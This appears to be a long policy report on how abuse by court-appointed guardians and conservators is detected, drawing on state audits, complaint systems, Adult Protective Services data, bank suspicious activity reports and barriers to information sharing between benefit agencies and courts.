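In late 2015 Texas began sending state specialists to go through its counties' guardianship files. By 2019 they had reviewed 30,416 cases in 38 counties, according to Boyko and colleagues. Required reports were missing in 41% of cases. In 3,390 cases, or about one in nine, the person under guardianship had died without the court knowing. The specialists recommended closing 18,819 cases, which left 11,597 active ones. Having so many inactive cases on the books must have made it harder for courts to notice which guardians had stopped reporting.

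Some guardians forget to file reports and others never understood that they had to, so a missing report isn't proof of abuse. But a court that hasn't noticed a person's death is clearly not reading annual reports about them, and it would also miss a theft described in one. Many smaller counties still struggled to follow up on overdue reports after the state's review gave them a complete spreadsheet of their cases.

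Minnesota offers an even clearer comparison because its auditors examine only money. The Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor's *Guardianship of Adults* (2025) evaluated how the state's courts supervise private guardians who make personal decisions. The courts estimated that about 30,400 adults had such a guardian. The main check on these guardians is an annual "personal well-being report" that they write themselves.

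The evaluators read the files of 62 cases, which contained 260 of these reports. Guardians had filed only 74 on time, and in half of the cases they had never filed one on time. Fifty reports were more than 60 days late. State law requires the court to order the guardian to explain such a delay, but courts had issued that order for only eight of the 50. One guardian ignored repeated demands for a report due in September 2023, and in March 2024 the court responded with an arrest warrant. Eleven months later the report was still missing, the police had not made the arrest, and the same person remained the sole guardian.

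Reports that did arrive often contained little information. Some guardians described the person's condition only as "No changes" or "happy". In a survey of judges and referees, 12% said that the reports always gave them enough information to judge whether medical care was adequate. A former guardian and conservator told the evaluators that the reports would have been easy to manipulate. Court staff could therefore read a full report without learning that the person was going hungry.

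Part of the difficulty is a disagreement about whether courts should look for problems themselves. One staff member told the evaluators that all court cases depend on people bringing issues to the court, and that courts have no duty to seek them out. This rule works badly when one party has dementia and the other controls their access to a telephone, though it is sensible when two companies are suing each other. The evaluators recommended a more active approach, but the courts replied that some of these tasks were not their responsibility without clearer instructions from the legislature, and that some changes would need more money.

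The Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor's *Recommendation Updates* reports that by 2026 the courts had not set up a systematic review of guardianships. The courts agreed that more review would help, but cited limits on staff and resources. They had begun to track guardians whom a judge had removed for cause, but still had no system for warning other judges about serious problems with a guardian's performance, a failure similar to the one that prompted the audit programme.

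### What court officials believe

The people who run court systems see guardians' reports and accountings as a useful way to discover possible abuse. Teaster and colleagues interviewed state court experts and surveyed state court administrative offices, and listed four main ways states learn of possible abuse by guardians. They listed reports and accountings first, followed by complaints, Adult Protective Services and court visitors. They added that all four are limited in practice, and that guardians may not file their reports and courts may not fully review them.

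One Minnesota judge told the Legislative Auditor that finding out whether guardians do their duty "is really driven by complaints" from relatives, friends or the person under guardianship, which leaves adults without family or friends very vulnerable. Another said that the court assumes everything is fine unless it learns otherwise.

None of the state experts had figures on confirmed abuse, so neither view is based on a count. Both can be true. Someone who oversees a state with professional auditors will see accountings lead to discoveries of abuse. A judge who receives a one-page report saying that a woman is "happy" will mostly hear about problems from her sister. Few courts audit, so the judges' description probably fits more of the country, at least for personal care.

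### Auditors outside the court

Auditors who work for a court may hesitate to report something that embarrasses its judges. In Palm Beach County, Florida, the auditors work for the county's clerk and comptroller instead. The clerk's Guardianship Fraud Unit conducts what the National Center for State Courts calls enhanced audits and reports its findings to the court. The clerk also set up an independent hotline for allegations of exploitation, which the National Center says accepts anonymous complaints. An employee who fears losing a job can therefore give the auditors a reason to open a file.

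This separation is especially valuable in the county where Judge Collin's wife was a conservator, because an auditor who answered to him would have been in an awkward position. But the unit still depends on judges to act on its reports, and the National Center gives no figures for how much abuse the unit has found.

New Mexico, the home of Ayudando Guardians, also uses auditors from outside the courts. Its judges used to track guardians' reports with spreadsheets, index cards or handwritten lists. In 2018 the courts arranged for the State Auditor to examine conservators' annual reports, and the state later paid for three full-time staff to continue the work. These auditors have no role in appointing conservators, so they have less reason to defend the court's choice.

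### Choosing which accounts to audit

Because full audits are expensive, some courts use warning flags to decide which accounts to audit fully. Most lists of flags come from the experience of court staff and include unpaid bills, cash withdrawals and large purchases. The National Center warns that these are signs of poor accounting and do not necessarily indicate exploitation. Minnesota's first flags also came largely from anecdotes and expert opinion, and its auditors found them so unhelpful that they did not consult them.

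Boyko and colleagues then tried to derive better flags from the audits themselves. They took about 60 facts about each of the 1,302 audited accounts, such as the size of the estate and the amount spent on clothing, and used statistical tests to narrow these to 12 promising ones. They then split the accounts into two equal groups and trained neural networks, a kind of machine learning model, to recognise level 4 accounts in the first group. They tested 12 networks on the second group, and the best one recognised 42 of the 53 level 4 accounts there, or 79%. This figure is probably too high, because the researchers chose the best network by its score on the same accounts they used to measure it. A hit rate also means little without the number of false alarms, since a system that flagged every account would score 100%.

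A further analysis turned the results into ten simple flags that a court could program into its software. They covered round-number transactions, the number of bank accounts, the conservator's fees and seven kinds of spending, such as groceries, vehicles and dining out. Boyko testified to the Senate in 2016 that the flags predictably identified accounts that would receive a level 4 rating.

The following year, the researchers applied the flags to the 680 new audits. The average number of flags per account rose from level 1 to level 3, as expected, but did not rise further at level 4. The researchers advised against building the flags into Minnesota's software or any other state's.

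The flags apparently picked out messy accounts, which a confused but honest daughter can produce and a careful thief has good reason to avoid. The data made this worse because conservators had entered all of it themselves, and did so inconsistently. One might enter Social Security income every month and another once a year. The researchers had no bank statements or receipts, and no earlier years for comparison. They suggested that future work look for changes in one person's account over time, so that a conservator's odd habits would matter less than a sudden increase in withdrawals.

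Flags don't have to be very accurate to be useful. Suppose that 80 of 1,000 accounts would receive a level 4 rating, and that a set of flags picks out 60 of these along with 180 of the other 920. Three-quarters of the flagged accounts would be false alarms, but auditors could find 60 of the 80 problem accounts by auditing 240 files instead of 1,000. At eight hours per file, this would save more than 6,000 hours. They would miss the other 20 problem accounts, which might belong to the most careful thieves.

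The National Center has since planned a two-year trial, at two sites, of machine learning that looks for anomalies in third-party financial data and alerts the court. This system would not rely on the conservator's own entries. The failure of the ten flags is weak evidence of what current AI could do with bank statements and receipts, because the best network in the earlier project had a single layer of eight artificial neurons and was trained on about 650 accounts. But any new system should have to pass the test that the flags failed, on accounts from a later year that were not used to design it.

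Courts would also need to keep auditing some accounts at random. If auditors open only the files that a system flags, they won't find out what it misses. Minnesota was auditing first accounts whether or not they looked suspicious, so it could discover that its flags didn't work.

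## Complaints from relatives and reports to protective services

Without auditors like Minnesota's, a court may learn of a guardian's misconduct only when somebody complains. The complaint might come from a sister whose calls go unanswered, a care worker who notices a resident's clothes no longer fit, or the person under guardianship. Any of them could go to the court, Adult Protective Services, the police or, if the guardian is a professional, a licensing board. Each of these bodies may have reason to think somebody else is responsible for handling the complaint.

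### Getting a court to listen

The court that appointed the guardian has the most useful powers. The National Center on Elder Abuse's *Guardianship* lists several, including freezing accounts, sending an investigator, ordering repayment and removing the guardian. But reaching the judge can be difficult. Teaster and colleagues interviewed court officials in 16 states, only one of which had run a formal complaint process for several years. Another had just created one, two had a hotline, and three had no complaint process but offered a form for requesting a review of the case. One official admitted that the court didn't make its form easy enough to find on the web.

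Elsewhere the response depends on the judge. Some act on a phone call or an email, while others require a formal motion, which most people would need a lawyer to write. They do so because judges should not normally hear one side of a case in private. Idaho's rules make an exception for complaints about guardians, according to the National Center for State Courts' *Supporting Victims of Conservator Exploitation* (2018). Washington State accepts an ordinary letter, but the District of Columbia requires people to complete every section of a two-page form, and Wyoming requires a "verified writing", meaning a sworn statement. Washington and Wyoming also allow the court to charge legal costs to anyone involved in a complaint, which may deter honest relatives who can't yet prove anything as much as spiteful ones.

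Relatives who look for a lawyer often fail to find one. Families have told the American Bar Association that they cannot afford private lawyers and that legal aid programmes won't take these cases. Even those who can pay say few lawyers are willing to sue a professional guardian, especially if the guardian is also a lawyer. Some lawyers also believe they cannot represent someone a court has found incapable, although the National Center for State Courts cites a 2016 law review article that concluded the legal barriers were not real.

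The guardian may be able to pay for a lawyer out of the ward's estate. If a niece suspects that her aunt's guardian has taken $5,000, but a dispute would cost the aunt $20,000, the niece can reasonably decide to say nothing even if she is right.

### Protective services and the police

Anyone can report suspected abuse to Adult Protective Services, usually by calling a hotline. Staff then decide whether the report falls within the agency's remit. In fiscal year 2023, the most recent year with national data according to the Congressional Research Service's *Adult Protective Services* (2026), agencies received about 1.53 million reports and accepted 58% of them for investigation.

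Protective services may be unable to take a report because of the adult's age, disability or where the adult lives. The last limit matters for guardianship because many people with guardians live in care facilities. According to the Administration for Community Living's *Adult Maltreatment Report 2023*, agencies in 38 states said in a 2021 survey that they investigated abuse in at least one kind of residential facility. In other states, such reports go to the bodies that license or regulate facilities, which may be well placed to inspect a nursing home but not to examine a guardian's bank account.

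Even when the report qualifies, the guardianship can make a response less likely. The National Center on Elder Abuse says it is difficult to get protective services to respond consistently when an adult already appears "protected" by a court-appointed guardian. In a 2021 paper summarised by Teaster and colleagues, Anetzberger and Thurston found similar assumptions in several institutions. Protective services may not pursue a guardian because they think the court is already punishing bad ones. Courts may not refer cases to protective services or the police, and the police may regard abuse by a guardian as a civil matter.

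The police view is understandable. A neighbour who withdraws $3,000 from an old man's account has probably stolen it, but the man's guardian may be entitled to withdraw the same sum. To tell whether the guardian stole it, an officer would need to know what the court had authorised and where the money went. Nobody has measured how often the police drop these complaints. The National Center for State Courts says it is not known whether the police pursue such complaints, alert the court or defer to it. None of the officials Teaster and colleagues interviewed described any contact from the police about a guardian's actions.

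Contact between protective services and courts is patchy. Officials from only five states said that protective services tell the court when a report involves a guardian. In one of the five, the agency files about half of all petitions asking the court to review a guardianship. An official elsewhere said that a court might have "no idea that an investigation is pending", and another said that protective services had no way to determine whether a report involved a guardian.

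Courts often don't pass information to protective services either. In the 2014 survey, courts that had acted against a guardian for serious misconduct had sent a report to protective services in only 39% of cases. In the other 61%, the agency could have learned about the guardian only from someone else.

### Licensing and certification boards

A board can take away a professional guardian's licence, but in most cases the guardian is a family member, such as a son or sister, over whom the board has no power. Boards also receive complaints they can't deal with. Washington State's board closed 30 grievances in 2018. It dismissed 15 for lack of jurisdiction, ten because the conduct wasn't something it could act on, and four for lack of evidence. The remaining one ended in an advisory letter.

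The Center for Guardianship Certification, which certifies guardians nationally, had 1,301 certified guardians in 2017 and received eight complaints that year, according to the National Center for State Courts. Between 2012 and 2021 it received 69 complaints, which led to six revocations and a few lesser penalties. A complaint must include proof and identify the specific professional standards that the guardian broke. A nursing assistant who notices that a resident never gets any spending money probably cannot do either.

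People seem to complain far more when complaining is easier. Teaster and colleagues describe an unnamed state that has its own investigators for fraud by guardians. Officials there counted 1,800 allegations against professional guardians, 26 times the number of complaints the national certifier received in ten years. The comparison is rough, because one complaint can contain several allegations and the state's figure has no stated period. Still, the difference probably arises because people complain more when somebody is there to investigate. It is hard to believe that professional guardians in one state behave so much worse than certified guardians across the country.

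Investigators found that the guardian had violated a law or professional standard in 13% of the 1,800 allegations. The vast majority of these violations were technical, but the most serious included theft and manslaughter. An official from what may be the same state said that 86% of allegations could not be substantiated, either because the facts were wrong or because investigators couldn't collect enough evidence. The official did not separate these two reasons, although they have very different implications for the person under guardianship.

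### Who reports to protective services

Thirty states supplied the Administration for Community Living with the source of the report for 465,955 investigations in fiscal year 2023:

| Who made the report | Investigations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 267,347 | 57.4% |
| Relatives | 63,266 | 13.6% |
| Friends, neighbours and other non-professionals | 37,476 | 8.0% |
| The adult concerned | 21,688 | 4.7% |
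| In-home caregivers or substitute decision-makers | 14,382 | 3.1% |
| Unknown or not recorded | 74,130 | 15.9% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some investigations had more than one source. Among investigations with a known source, professionals made reports in 68% and relatives in 16%.

The figures don't show that professionals discover four times as much abuse by guardians as relatives do. Nationally, 51.5% of investigations included an allegation of self-neglect, meaning that the adult was failing to look after themselves. Reports about guardians are a tiny part of the total and aren't identified separately. Relatives who suspect a guardian may also go straight to the court, and protective services never record those complaints.

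The professional category is broad, too. The Administration for Community Living's *NAMRS Codes, Values and Definitions*, the guide states use to submit these data, includes landlords and clergy among the people who meet an adult through their work. A court clerk who became suspicious while reading an accounting would probably also count as a professional. The national figures therefore can't show how much abuse is found through routine review and how much through outside channels. They also don't identify who first noticed the abuse, since a doctor may be passing on what a patient's daughter said.

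The table includes guardians as substitute decision-makers. An honest guardian who notices bruises after a weekend visit may report them, but an abusive guardian won't report their own conduct. If that guardian is also the adult's only close relative, two of the usual sources of reports are lost.

The 4.7% of investigations that began with the adult concerned show that people in this position do sometimes complain. Court officials told Teaster and colleagues that some complaints about guardians come from the person under guardianship, often someone who believes that the guardian is stealing from them. Some of these beliefs may be symptoms of dementia and others are surely correct, but an investigator can't tell which without checking the person's finances.

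Investigations do not always establish whether an allegation is true. In the 36 states with detailed data, investigators substantiated 15% of allegations of financial exploitation and 16% of allegations of neglect by someone else, compared with 46% for self-neglect. They classed another 15% of the financial allegations as inconclusive. It is much easier to confirm that a man has no food in his house than to establish that his nephew had no right to cash a cheque.

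### How many abusive guardians the agencies find

In the best-known study of abuse by people with formal authority over an older adult's affairs, researchers collected substantiated protective services cases over ten months from selected counties in California, Florida, North Carolina, New Hampshire, Nevada and Texas. Teaster and colleagues report that the cases involved 102 such decision-makers. Ninety held a power of attorney, seven were representative payees, and only five were guardians.

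*Abuse of Vulnerable Older Adults by Designated Surrogate Decision Makers* (Bolkan, Teaster and colleagues, 2020), a conference abstract from the same project, gives different numbers. It describes more than 400 substantiated cases, 47% of which involved someone who held formal authority or claimed to. About 8% of these people, or roughly 15, were apparently guardians. The inclusion of people who only claimed authority may explain the difference. By either count, guardians were fewer than one in ten.

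These counts don't show whether guardians are safer than people with a power of attorney, because the published summaries don't give the number of older people in those counties who had each arrangement. If 18 times as many had given someone a power of attorney as had a guardian, the 90 cases involving a power of attorney and the five involving a guardian would represent the same risk.

The study was also limited to people aged 65 or over living in the community, so it left out nursing home residents and younger adults with disabilities. Care home residents were prominent among the victims in the press cases, and younger adults were prominent among those in Minnesota's audits.

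Virginia's legislative audit commission found that protective services statewide had named 20 guardians in substantiated cases between fiscal years 2019 and 2021, or about seven a year. All 20 were relatives or friends of the adults under their guardianship. Nineteen cases were for neglect, and one was for financial exploitation. The commission concluded that the extent of mistreatment was unknown.

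One case of financial exploitation in three years is a very low count. In Minnesota, which has about two-thirds of Virginia's population, follow-up of worrying audits found 31 cases in about three and a half years. Minnesota defined exploitation more broadly, but the division of work in Virginia probably explains much of the gap. Virginia's protective services staff read guardians' reports on the person's welfare, while lawyers called commissioners of accounts examine the finances. A commissioner who finds money missing may report this to the court, and the case may never enter the protective services count.

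Virginia's arrangement also makes the usual contrast between courts and outsiders less clear. When protective services staff discover neglect by reading a guardian's annual report, they are doing routine review, even though they work for a different agency. Teaster and colleagues suggest that reading these reports makes Virginia's agency more likely than others to identify abusive guardians. The summary of the 20 cases doesn't show how many were discovered through an annual report.

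Low counts like these could mean that few guardians abuse anyone, or that few cases reach an office that records them. Anetzberger and Thurston interviewed nine judges who regularly handle guardianships. None thought that abuse by guardians was prevalent, but almost all could describe at least one case. Their answers are equally consistent with abuse being rare and with judges hearing only about the cases that get past all the obstacles above.

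The evidence for under-recording is stronger. Courts mostly don't refer misconduct to protective services, the main multi-state study excluded people in care facilities, and one state with investigators received many times more allegations than the national certifier. The counts of 20 guardians in Virginia and eight complaints to a certifier are therefore only minimums. This doesn't show that abuse is common, and most guardians may well be honest.

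Data on abuse may improve slowly. According to the Congressional Research Service, a federal rule published in 2024 sets the first national standards for protective services, including common definitions and yearly performance data, and gives states until May 2028 to comply. The rule will improve data on abuse by guardians only if caseworkers record that the alleged abuser is a guardian. Fewer than half of the states now send details about abusers to the federal database.

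### What relatives know and what they want

Court officials generally rank guardians' reports and accountings first for detecting abuse, but one told Teaster and colleagues that a complaint process is "frankly the best way to catch it", because much abuse is hard to see in those documents. A clerk can spot a missing $40,000 but won't know, as her brother would, that a woman no longer has the wedding ring she always wore. He may also know that she hated the cousin now paid as her carer, or that the roof repairs listed in the accounts were never done.

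The same brother may expect to inherit, which gives him a strong motive to look for theft, since stolen money would reduce his share. But money spent on a better nursing home reduces it just as much, so he may object to good care as strongly as to theft. If he complains to a court about "wasted" money, the court has to work out whether the money was stolen or spent on care.

Sometimes the complaining relative is the abuser. The National Center for State Courts points out that a court may have appointed a conservator to protect the estate from a family member, who is still a party to the case and can object to the conservator's actions. That person may complain more persistently than anyone else. Officials also spoke of complaints from "disgruntled" relatives, a word that could describe either a relative who can no longer steal the money or one who has good reason to be angry.

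Visiting disputes are hard to judge from a file. A guardian who wants to hide neglect has a reason to keep the family away. The National Center on Elder Abuse notes that guardians may also need to restrict contact with someone who has harmed the person, and can ask a court for a protective order. In both situations the court gets a letter from a relative saying that the guardian won't let them in. The relative hasn't seen the person and can't describe their condition, so the complaint looks weak when the abuse may be worst. Sending a court visitor to the home would help far more than reading more letters from either side.

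Courts and agencies should check complaints from relatives with mixed motives rather than ignore them, because even a greedy nephew can be right that a receipt was forged. They should treat a complaint mainly as a reason to obtain evidence that doesn't depend on the complainant, such as bank statements or a private conversation with the person under guardianship.

People outside the family have fewer of these conflicts but usually know less. The National Center on Elder Abuse describes Henrietta, an 88-year-old woman whose niece became her guardian, visited a few times and then stopped coming. A neighbour noticed that the house had gone quiet, got no answer when she knocked, and called the police and protective services. She could do this without knowing any guardianship law, but she would not have noticed neglect inside a locked ward or theft from a bank account.

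### Naming people who can watch the guardian

The Uniform Guardianship, Conservatorship, and Other Protective Arrangements Act, a model law approved in 2017, is meant to make better use of relatives. It has effect only in states whose legislatures adopt it. Under the act, the court's order must name people, not necessarily relatives, who are entitled to notice when a conservator files a report. The report includes an accounting, a list of services provided and an explanation of any departure from the approved plan. The people named can also see the underlying records, which the act otherwise closes to the public.

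The act also lets the person under guardianship, or anyone interested in their welfare, file a grievance with the court. The court must review it and hold a hearing if necessary, unless it has dealt with a similar grievance in the previous six months. This limit protects the court from repeated complaints, but it could also delay a hearing if the abuse continues after a first complaint has failed.

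The act's official comments praise the arrangement for using private individuals to monitor conservators "at minimal cost to the public". A sister who reads the accounts does so for free, and she can compare them with what she remembers of the house and the savings. But if the accounts go to an estranged son who has already tried to get at the money, they give him an up-to-date list of his mother's assets. The judge has to choose carefully who receives the accounts, often soon after first meeting the family. If the person has no close relatives or friends, there may be nobody suitable to name.

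We still don't know how well the device works. The National Center for State Courts has anecdotes of relatives who searched through court documents and spotted possible wrongdoing, but no figures on how many people receive the accountings, read them or alert the court. Courts could start to find out by recording whether each person who files a grievance was on the list and whether the accounting made them suspicious.

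## Reports from banks and benefit agencies

A guardian chooses what to put in an annual accounting, but the bank keeps its own record of every payment. If $4,000 goes from an old woman's account to her guardian's landlord, the bank has the date, amount and recipient immediately, while a court may wait a year for the accounting. A benefit agency likewise knows how much it pays each month and who receives it.

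A bank can see that a builder received $9,000, but not whether the roof still leaks. A benefit agency usually can't see where the money goes after paying it out.

### From a teller's suspicion to a Treasury filing

The Bank Secrecy Act requires US financial institutions to report suspected financial crime to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, known as FinCEN. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, studied how institutions use these reports when the victim is old. Drawing mainly on CFPB's *Suspicious Activity Reports on Elder Financial Exploitation* (2019), the process runs roughly as follows:

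1. A teller or a computer program notices something odd. The teller may see that a customer looks frightened of the carer standing next to him. Software may pick out a withdrawal that doesn't fit the customer's habits.
2. Staff look at earlier transactions on the account, and sometimes phone the customer.
3. They decide whether they must file a report. They must if the suspicious transactions add up to at least $5,000 and they have reason to suspect, for example, that the transactions involve a crime or have no lawful purpose. For money services businesses, such as money-transfer companies, the threshold is $2,000. Any institution may also report smaller sums voluntarily.
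4. The institution files an electronic form with FinCEN. It gives the dates and sums, describes what happened, and can tick a box for elder financial exploitation, which FinCEN added in 2013.
5. The report enters a database that investigators can search.

FinCEN's system does not notify the police or regulators when a report arrives. Many police forces can't search the database themselves, although they may be able to get reports through a state or regional contact. Institutions filed more than 4.1 million reports of all kinds in 2025, according to Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026). A report about one woman's savings may therefore go unread for a long time.

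Federal law also keeps the reports secret. Naomi Karp, a CFPB analyst, explained in the bureau's webinar *Elder Financial Exploitation Suspicious Activity Report, Issues and Trends* (2019) that a bank may not tell the victim's family it has filed one. Adult Protective Services cannot obtain a copy, and the police should not even tell the agency that a report exists. Access is generally limited to law enforcement and financial regulators, which leaves out the judge who supervises a guardian. The secrecy does help in guardianship cases, because it prevents the bank from discussing its suspicions with the guardian, who is the customer's representative.

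The bank can still report the same facts directly to protective services or the police. In 2013 eight federal regulators issued guidance saying that financial privacy law generally allows this. Many states require anyone who suspects financial exploitation to report it, and quite a few specifically require people who work in finance to do so. Several states, including Washington, Delaware, Kentucky and Texas, let an institution hold a suspicious transaction if it also reports the matter, and protect the institution and its employees from liability for doing so. Few other detectors can stop money before it leaves the account, whereas a niece who reads last year's accounting can only try to get it back.

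### What the filings contain

The CFPB counted the elder exploitation reports filed between April 2013 and December 2017, and its staff read a random sample of 1,051. Its shorter update, *Suspicious Activity Reports on Elder Financial Exploitation* (2021), gives figures for 2020. *Elder Financial Exploitation* (April 2024), from the Treasury's FinCEN, covers a year of reports starting in June 2022.

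| | CFPB, 2013–2017 | CFPB, 2020 | FinCEN, 2022–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | About 176,700 | 62,014 | 155,415 |
| Sum involved | $6 billion | $3.4 billion | $27 billion |
| Suspect known to the victim | 36% | Not given | About 20% |
| Relatives | 25% | Not given | Adult children in nearly 40% of thefts by known people |
| Fiduciaries | 7% | Not given | Not given |

The CFPB and FinCEN totals are not comparable, because the CFPB excluded the largest 1% of reports and FinCEN did not describe any similar exclusion. A few reports involve absurd amounts, such as a fake cheque for billions of dollars. The exclusion cut the CFPB's 2013–2017 total by 96%, to $6 billion, and the CFPB made the same adjustment for 2020. The sums also include failed attempts as well as losses, and FinCEN warned that its $27 billion may include duplicates and typing errors too.

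The number of reports also doesn't track the amount of abuse very closely. Money services businesses filed about 6,000 elder exploitation reports in 2015, 36,000 in 2017 and 12,000 in 2020. Exploitation is unlikely to have risen sixfold and then fallen by two-thirds. During those years the federal government was bringing cases against large money-transfer companies, partly for failing to file reports, which probably explains some of the rise. In the year FinCEN analyzed, 4,472 institutions filed reports, but two banks filed a third of them, so an old person's chance of having a theft reported may depend a good deal on where they bank.

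Bank reports are more relevant to guardianship than reports from money services businesses, such as money-transfer companies. In the CFPB's sample, the victim knew the suspect in two-thirds of reports from banks and credit unions, but in only 2% of those from money services businesses, which mostly reported scams by strangers. FinCEN divided its reports into scams by strangers (about 80%) and thefts by people the victim knew (about 20%), and cautioned that scams are reported more often but are not necessarily more common. Adult children were the most frequent suspects in the thefts, followed by professional carers.

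The 40% figure for adult children is less reliable than its source suggests. FinCEN reports that two cases, one of over $3 million and one of over $2 million, raised the average theft from $70,695 to $98,863. Two cases could raise the average that much only if it was calculated from around 200 reports. The 40% figure comes from a manual review that probably covered a similar number, out of about 31,000 reports of theft.

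Older people lost more money to suspects with legal authority over their finances (fiduciaries) than to other suspects. In cases where the older person bore the whole loss, the CFPB found an average loss of $83,600 when the suspect was a fiduciary, compared with $42,700 for relatives and $17,000 for strangers. Some fiduciaries are also relatives, so these groups overlap. The suspicious activity lasted 120 days on average, but 197 days when the suspect was a relative. The thefts probably lasted longer than this, since the figures cover only the activity the institution could identify.

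### Whether anyone else heard

Only 28% of the reports in the CFPB's sample mentioned that the institution had also told a local, state or federal authority. 23% mentioned telling protective services, and 7% mentioned telling the police. Slightly more than half of the reports from banks and credit unions mentioned such contact, compared with 1% of those from money services businesses. The true rates could be higher, because an institution might call protective services without noting it on the form.

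For a person under guardianship, the call to protective services is probably the most useful part of the process, because it reaches somebody who can visit them. But protective services often don't tell the court about a report involving a guardian, so the judge may still not learn what the bank reported. The bank usually doesn't learn the outcome either. Karp said that confidentiality duties prevent protective services from sharing it, which banks find frustrating. Banks therefore have little way of learning which of their suspicions were right.

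The CFPB made a rare attempt to estimate something close to a detection rate. It applied a survey estimate that 5.2% of older adults are financially exploited in a year to 71 million people aged 60 and over, which gave more than 3.5 million victims. The 63,500 reports in 2017 would then cover less than 2% of cases. But the survey estimate counts only exploitation by relatives and carers, whereas about half of the reports concern strangers. If 36% of the 2017 reports concerned people the victim knew, as in the whole sample, those reports would cover roughly 0.6% of cases of exploitation by relatives and carers.

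Nobody should therefore assume that a bank has noticed, although this doesn't mean banks overlook 99% of what they could see. Some relatives steal cash from a drawer, and others take sums too small to require a report.

Banks sometimes reported cases that someone else had noticed first. The CFPB wrote composite accounts of common patterns in the filings. In its example of exploitation by a family member with power of attorney, the victim's daughter contacts the bank about her brother, and the bank then finds withdrawals at casinos and liquor stores.

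### Why guardians are hard to see

None of these analyses separates guardians from other suspects. FinCEN has no category for them. The CFPB's 7%, about 74 of the 1,051 reports in its sample, groups guardians with trustees, representative payees and people with a power of attorney. In the six-state study of protective services cases, five of the 102 decision-makers were guardians. If the same proportion held among the CFPB's 74 reports, three or four would have concerned a guardian, too few to draw conclusions from.

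The database may contain this information. CFPB staff grouped reports that mentioned guardianship with those that mentioned dementia or other diminished capacity, so at least some banks evidently record guardianship. Investigators with lawful access could search the narratives for "guardian" and "conservator". They would need to read the results carefully, because the suspect in a report about a person under guardianship may be a carer or a stranger, and the guardian may have raised the alarm.

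A better count would still miss many abusive guardians, because the usual warning signs work poorly against them. FinCEN's advisory to financial institutions (2011) lists as one sign a new carer or relative who starts handling an older person's money "without proper documentation", but a guardian has a court order. Other signs include an older customer who knows little about their own finances, a sudden change in how they manage their money, and repeated failure to reach them. All of these are normal when a court has just appointed a guardian for someone with dementia.

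The follow-up call also fails to detect abuse by a guardian. In another of the CFPB's composite cases, a credit union notices large withdrawals and phones the member, who knows nothing about them and identifies the person cashing the cheques as her carer. If a guardian were taking the money instead, the credit union would probably phone the guardian, who would say that everything was fine.

Software that compares a customer's spending with their past habits has a similar weakness. It may raise a false alert when an honest guardian closes three old accounts, opens a new one, sells a house and starts paying a nursing home $8,000 a month, because this looks nothing like the person's earlier spending. It may also miss a dishonest guardian who takes $900 a month from the beginning, because by the following year the payments look regular. They would total more than the $5,000 threshold after six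 months, but somebody would need a reason to add them up.

FinCEN found that people who stole from older adults they knew made little or no effort to disguise the payments, and often paid their own bills with the money. A bank that checked could easily catch a guardian who paid a car loan from the ward's account. FinCEN also found that thieves tend to avoid bank staff by using cash machines and online transfers, so a computer program is increasingly likely to do the checking.

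A report that names a guardian is still only a suspicion. CFPB staff read what institutions had written but not the supporting documents, and neither agency followed the cases to see how many allegations were true. These filings are therefore better evidence of what banks find suspicious than of how much theft there is.

### Benefit agencies that cannot tell the court

A representative payee, who manages someone's benefits, may also be the person's guardian. The Social Security Administration has over 550,000 payees for people over 65 alone, according to the National Center for State Courts, and the Department of Veterans Affairs and the federal personnel office run smaller programmes. Nobody knows how many payees are also guardians. Almost two-thirds of respondents to the 2014 survey of courts did not know what share of their conservators were also Social Security payees.

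When the same person is both benefit payee and conservator, misuse of the benefits is an obvious reason to worry about everything else that person controls. For example, Social Security might discover that a man has been spending his aunt's $1,500 monthly benefit on himself. As her conservator, he might also control her house and $200,000 in savings. The agency can give the benefit to another payee, but the court may leave him in charge of the rest because nobody tells the court what he did.

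Social Security says the federal Privacy Act prevents it from telling state courts about payees who misuse benefits. The Act generally stops federal agencies from disclosing records about a person without that person's consent, and a finding of misuse is a record about the payee. Some caution is reasonable, because an allegation that later proves false could lead a court to remove an honest guardian. But the rule is hard to defend once the agency has established misuse, because it puts the payee's privacy ahead of the interests of the person whose money is missing.

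The Act binds only federal agencies, so it did not stop Nebraska's state auditors from alerting the county attorney to Judith Widener.

Courts are also at fault. The Government Accountability Office found in 2004 that federal agencies and courts did not systematically notify each other when they discovered abuse by a guardian or payee, and it repeated the concern in 2010, 2011 and 2016. If a judge removes a conservator for theft but doesn't tell Social Security, the conservator may keep collecting the victim's benefits. The Privacy Act does not apply to state courts, so it doesn't prevent them from reporting the abuse.

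Congress took a modest step in 2018, when the Strengthening Protections for Social Security Beneficiaries Act required Social Security to commission a study of the opportunities for and barriers to sharing information with state courts. Social Security had also appointed a regional liaison to each of 26 state groups working on guardianship reform. Liaisons can explain how the system works, but they can't share legally protected records. In 2023 Teaster and colleagues were still recommending that Social Security and Veterans Affairs address the barriers to sharing information.

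Courts might avoid part of the problem through consent. A judge could ask every new guardian whether they are also a payee and, if so, require them, as a condition of appointment, to give the agency written permission to report any misuse to the court. An honest guardian would lose little by signing. The agency would still have to agree to make these reports, and someone at the court would have to read them.

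Banks are unlikely to fill this gap. Only 3% of the elder exploitation reports filed in 2020 directly involved a government payment, up from 1% in 2019. A benefit that is deposited and spent every month looks normal to the bank, whoever is spending it.

### Comparing the guardian's account with the bank's

A court can use bank records to check a guardian's figures without waiting for the bank to become suspicious. Justia's *2005 California Probate Code Sections 2890-2893* (2005) requires a financial institution to notify the court when a guardian or conservator takes control of an asset it holds. The notice identifies the guardian, the institution and the court case. A clerk can then compare these notices with the guardian's inventory, and an account that appears in only one of them needs explaining. This can reveal accounts the guardian left out, because the guardian can't easily stop the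 bank from notifying the court.

The later checks are less independent because the guardian supplies the account statements. The current rules, in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), require accountings to include statements that show the closing balance. The court may accept a printout of an electronic statement if the guardian verifies that nobody has altered it, but this is little protection against a guardian willing to forge one, as Ayudando's owners did. Getting statements directly from the bank would be safer, but it would require some work by the bank and a secure way to send them.

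Comparing a guardian's report with the bank's closing balance can reveal missing money, but not theft disguised as an expense. Suppose a guardian reports that a man began the year with $80,000, received $24,000, spent $30,000 and ended with $74,000. If the bank's closing balance is $61,000, a clerk can quickly see that $13,000 is missing. But if the guardian took the $13,000 and listed it as home care, the reported spending would be $43,000 and both records would end at $61,000. To catch this, the court would need the bank's list of individual payments, which might show that the "home care" money went to the guardian's credit card.

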